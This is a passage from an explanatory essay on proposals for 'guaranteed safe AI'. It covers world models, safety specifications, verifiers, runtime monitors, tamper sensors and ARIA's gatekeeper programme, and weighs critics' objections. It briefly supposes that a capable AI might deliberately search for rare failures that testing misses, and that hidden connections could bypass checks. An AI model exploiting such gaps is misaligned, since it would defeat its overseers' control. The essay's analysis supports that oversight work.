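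*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on 900 cats and 100 dogs, 86% on 100 cats and 900 dogs, and 90.7% with the proportions found in Germany. Two competent testers could therefore disagree about whether the classifier meets a promised accuracy of 90%.

Wiesbrock proposes to attach probabilities to the list of conditions. Even 20 yes-or-no conditions have over a million combinations, too many to specify a probability for each, so the engineer states how common each condition is by itself and describes the known dependencies, for example that it is colder in winter. An algorithm works out the remaining probabilities and draws test cases from the resulting distribution.

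The combinations that the algorithm fills in are also where an error would be most dangerous. Suppose there is fog 5% of the time and a signal lamp is faulty 2% of the time. If the two are independent, they coincide 0.1% of the time. If damp weather causes the faults, they could coincide up to 2% of the time, twenty times as often. The individual rates are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing about the effect of damp or measuring how often fog and faults occur together.

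### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to use proofs of this kind to control the most capable AI systems. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that such proofs are the only way to keep control of AI that can do everything people can. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework with three parts: a world model (corresponding to E), a safety specification (corresponding to Φ) and a verifier. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm rather than absolute.

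The case rests on five premises:

1. Tests cannot exclude rare failures, and a hostile person or a capable AI may search for them deliberately.
2. People can safely check a proof even if they do not trust the AI that found it.
3. People can state mathematically which outcomes count as harm.
4. People can model the relevant part of the world accurately enough, or at least cautiously enough.
5. Hardware and software can block every action that has no proof.

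If all of these are true, people could get useful work from an AI system without understanding it or trusting its motives.

The theorems on black-box testing support the claim about rare failures. Ordinary software companies can often accept rare failures because they can fix a bug once a customer reports it. But attackers look for the inputs that random tests miss, and some failures are irreversible. Chip makers use formal methods more than software companies do because a fault in a finished chip is expensive to correct, though even they verify only parts of their designs.

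The Lean proofs of autumn 2026 show that the claim about checking proofs has become much stronger since 2024. But experts needed several weeks to check the definitions in the Yang–Mills proof, which were already mathematical, and nobody has a comparable definition of harm to a person or a society.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI have focused on the world model. Tegmark and Omohundro hope for DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make anything dangerous, but proving that an arbitrary sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated about 20 minutes of the life of a bacterial cell that other scientists had reduced to its essential genes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, all of them more complicated, and a virus may take years to cause harm.

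The critics add that even a perfect model would need data about the starting conditions. In 2024, scientists at Google and Harvard finished mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map took up 1.4 petabytes. A map of an entire brain at the same level of detail would take up about 1.4 billion terabytes and would be out of date before it was finished.

Defenders reply that the critics are attacking a more ambitious proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made. A DNA synthesis machine could come with a proof that it never produces any sequence on a list of known pathogens. The proof would need no model of the body because it concerns the machine's software. It would be readily achievable, and the machine would be a real obstacle to anyone trying to recreate smallpox.

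However, a proof of the narrower claim is further from showing that harm will be prevented. It would ensure that the machine always applies the list, but a harmful sequence may not be on the list, or a customer may order it in short pieces from several suppliers and join them later. Biologists would have to keep the list up to date, and investigators would have to look for suspicious combinations of orders.

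### Cautious models and monitors

Another reply is that a model can be conservative without being exact. A bridge engineer does not know the weight of every lorry that will cross, and so designs for the heaviest load the law allows. A proof for a drone could assume only that the wind never exceeds 20 metres per second, and would then cover every pattern of gusts within that limit. The ACAS Xu analysis could be extended in the same way to intruders that turn, though fewer controllers will pass as the intruder is allowed more manoeuvres.

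This works when people know how bad the unknown factors can get and which direction is dangerous, as with a bridge, where heavier lorries are worse. The effects of a chatbot's reply have no such scale, since someone might ignore it, post it online or use it to persuade a crowd. No reply would count as safe under a model that allowed for everything a reader could do, just as no car would count as safe if an oncoming driver could always swerve.

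The limit on the probability of harm faces the objection that Littlewood and Strigini raised about simulators. The overall risk is at most

(probability of harm if the model is right) + (probability that the model is wrong).

If a proof limits the probability of failure under a model of the world to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, the total probability of failure can be as high as about 1%. Only evidence about the model can reduce that total much.

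Monitors can reduce the danger by checking the assumptions while the system runs. Vancomycert's model, for instance, predicts the concentration at the next dose. If it predicts 12 units and the laboratory measures 18, the patient's kidneys may be failing. The pump could then stop and alert a doctor. A hospital could add this check without any further proof about the network.

A monitor needs a quantity it can measure and a safe response still available when the alarm sounds. The pump has both, and its safe response is to delay the dose, which is usually less dangerous than an overdose. A drone that meets a wind of 25 metres per second above a city may have no safe place to land within its remaining range. Its designers would have to set the alarm well below 20 metres per second, and so ground the drone on many days when it could have flown safely.

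Critics also doubt that a buyer could tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them. A DNA machine might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden connection that bypasses the check. Someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot tell which model is answering. Defenders suggest sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's secret keys if anyone opens the case. These could show that nobody has altered the machine since it left the factory. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the factory built what the proof describes, and AI companies would have to give them access.

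### AI-written models, and what projects have delivered

In 2024, the critics expected AI to help with proofs long before it helped with models, and feared that AI systems able to build models would arrive too late for those models to help control them. The first prediction fits the events of 2026 well. An AI system can also draft a model or look for cases that its human designers forgot, such as the moon at Thule. It cannot make an experiment on patients finish sooner, and a proof checker cannot detect that a model describes the kidneys incorrectly.

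The critics compare guaranteed safe AI with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check its landing software for internal faults, but the tool did not cover the parachute, the dust or a short circuit. The critics cite an estimate that software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in a Mars mission. Even perfect software would therefore leave the other 80%, though the engineers still had good reason to remove the risk they could.

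The largest project in this area is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched in 2024 with Dalrymple as its director. It set out to build tools for people and AI systems to write world models and specifications together, and a "gatekeeper" that checks an AI system's proposals before anyone acts on them. Its early grants went mainly to mathematicians and computer scientists working on the underlying theory. By the end of 2025, the programme had published theory and early software but no certificate for a system in commercial use.

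Smaller projects have gone all the way from a world model to a checked proof. Vancomycert, the collision-avoidance proofs and the work on the taxiing aircraft all have the three parts of Dalrymple and colleagues' framework. Their world models contain between two and about ten changing quantities, such as a concentration or a distance, connected by equations that engineers already use. ARIA's own example of a suitable task, balancing supply and demand on an electricity grid, is far larger but of the same kind. Operators measure the grid continuously and know the physical laws that govern it, so they can find out within seconds if the model is wrong.
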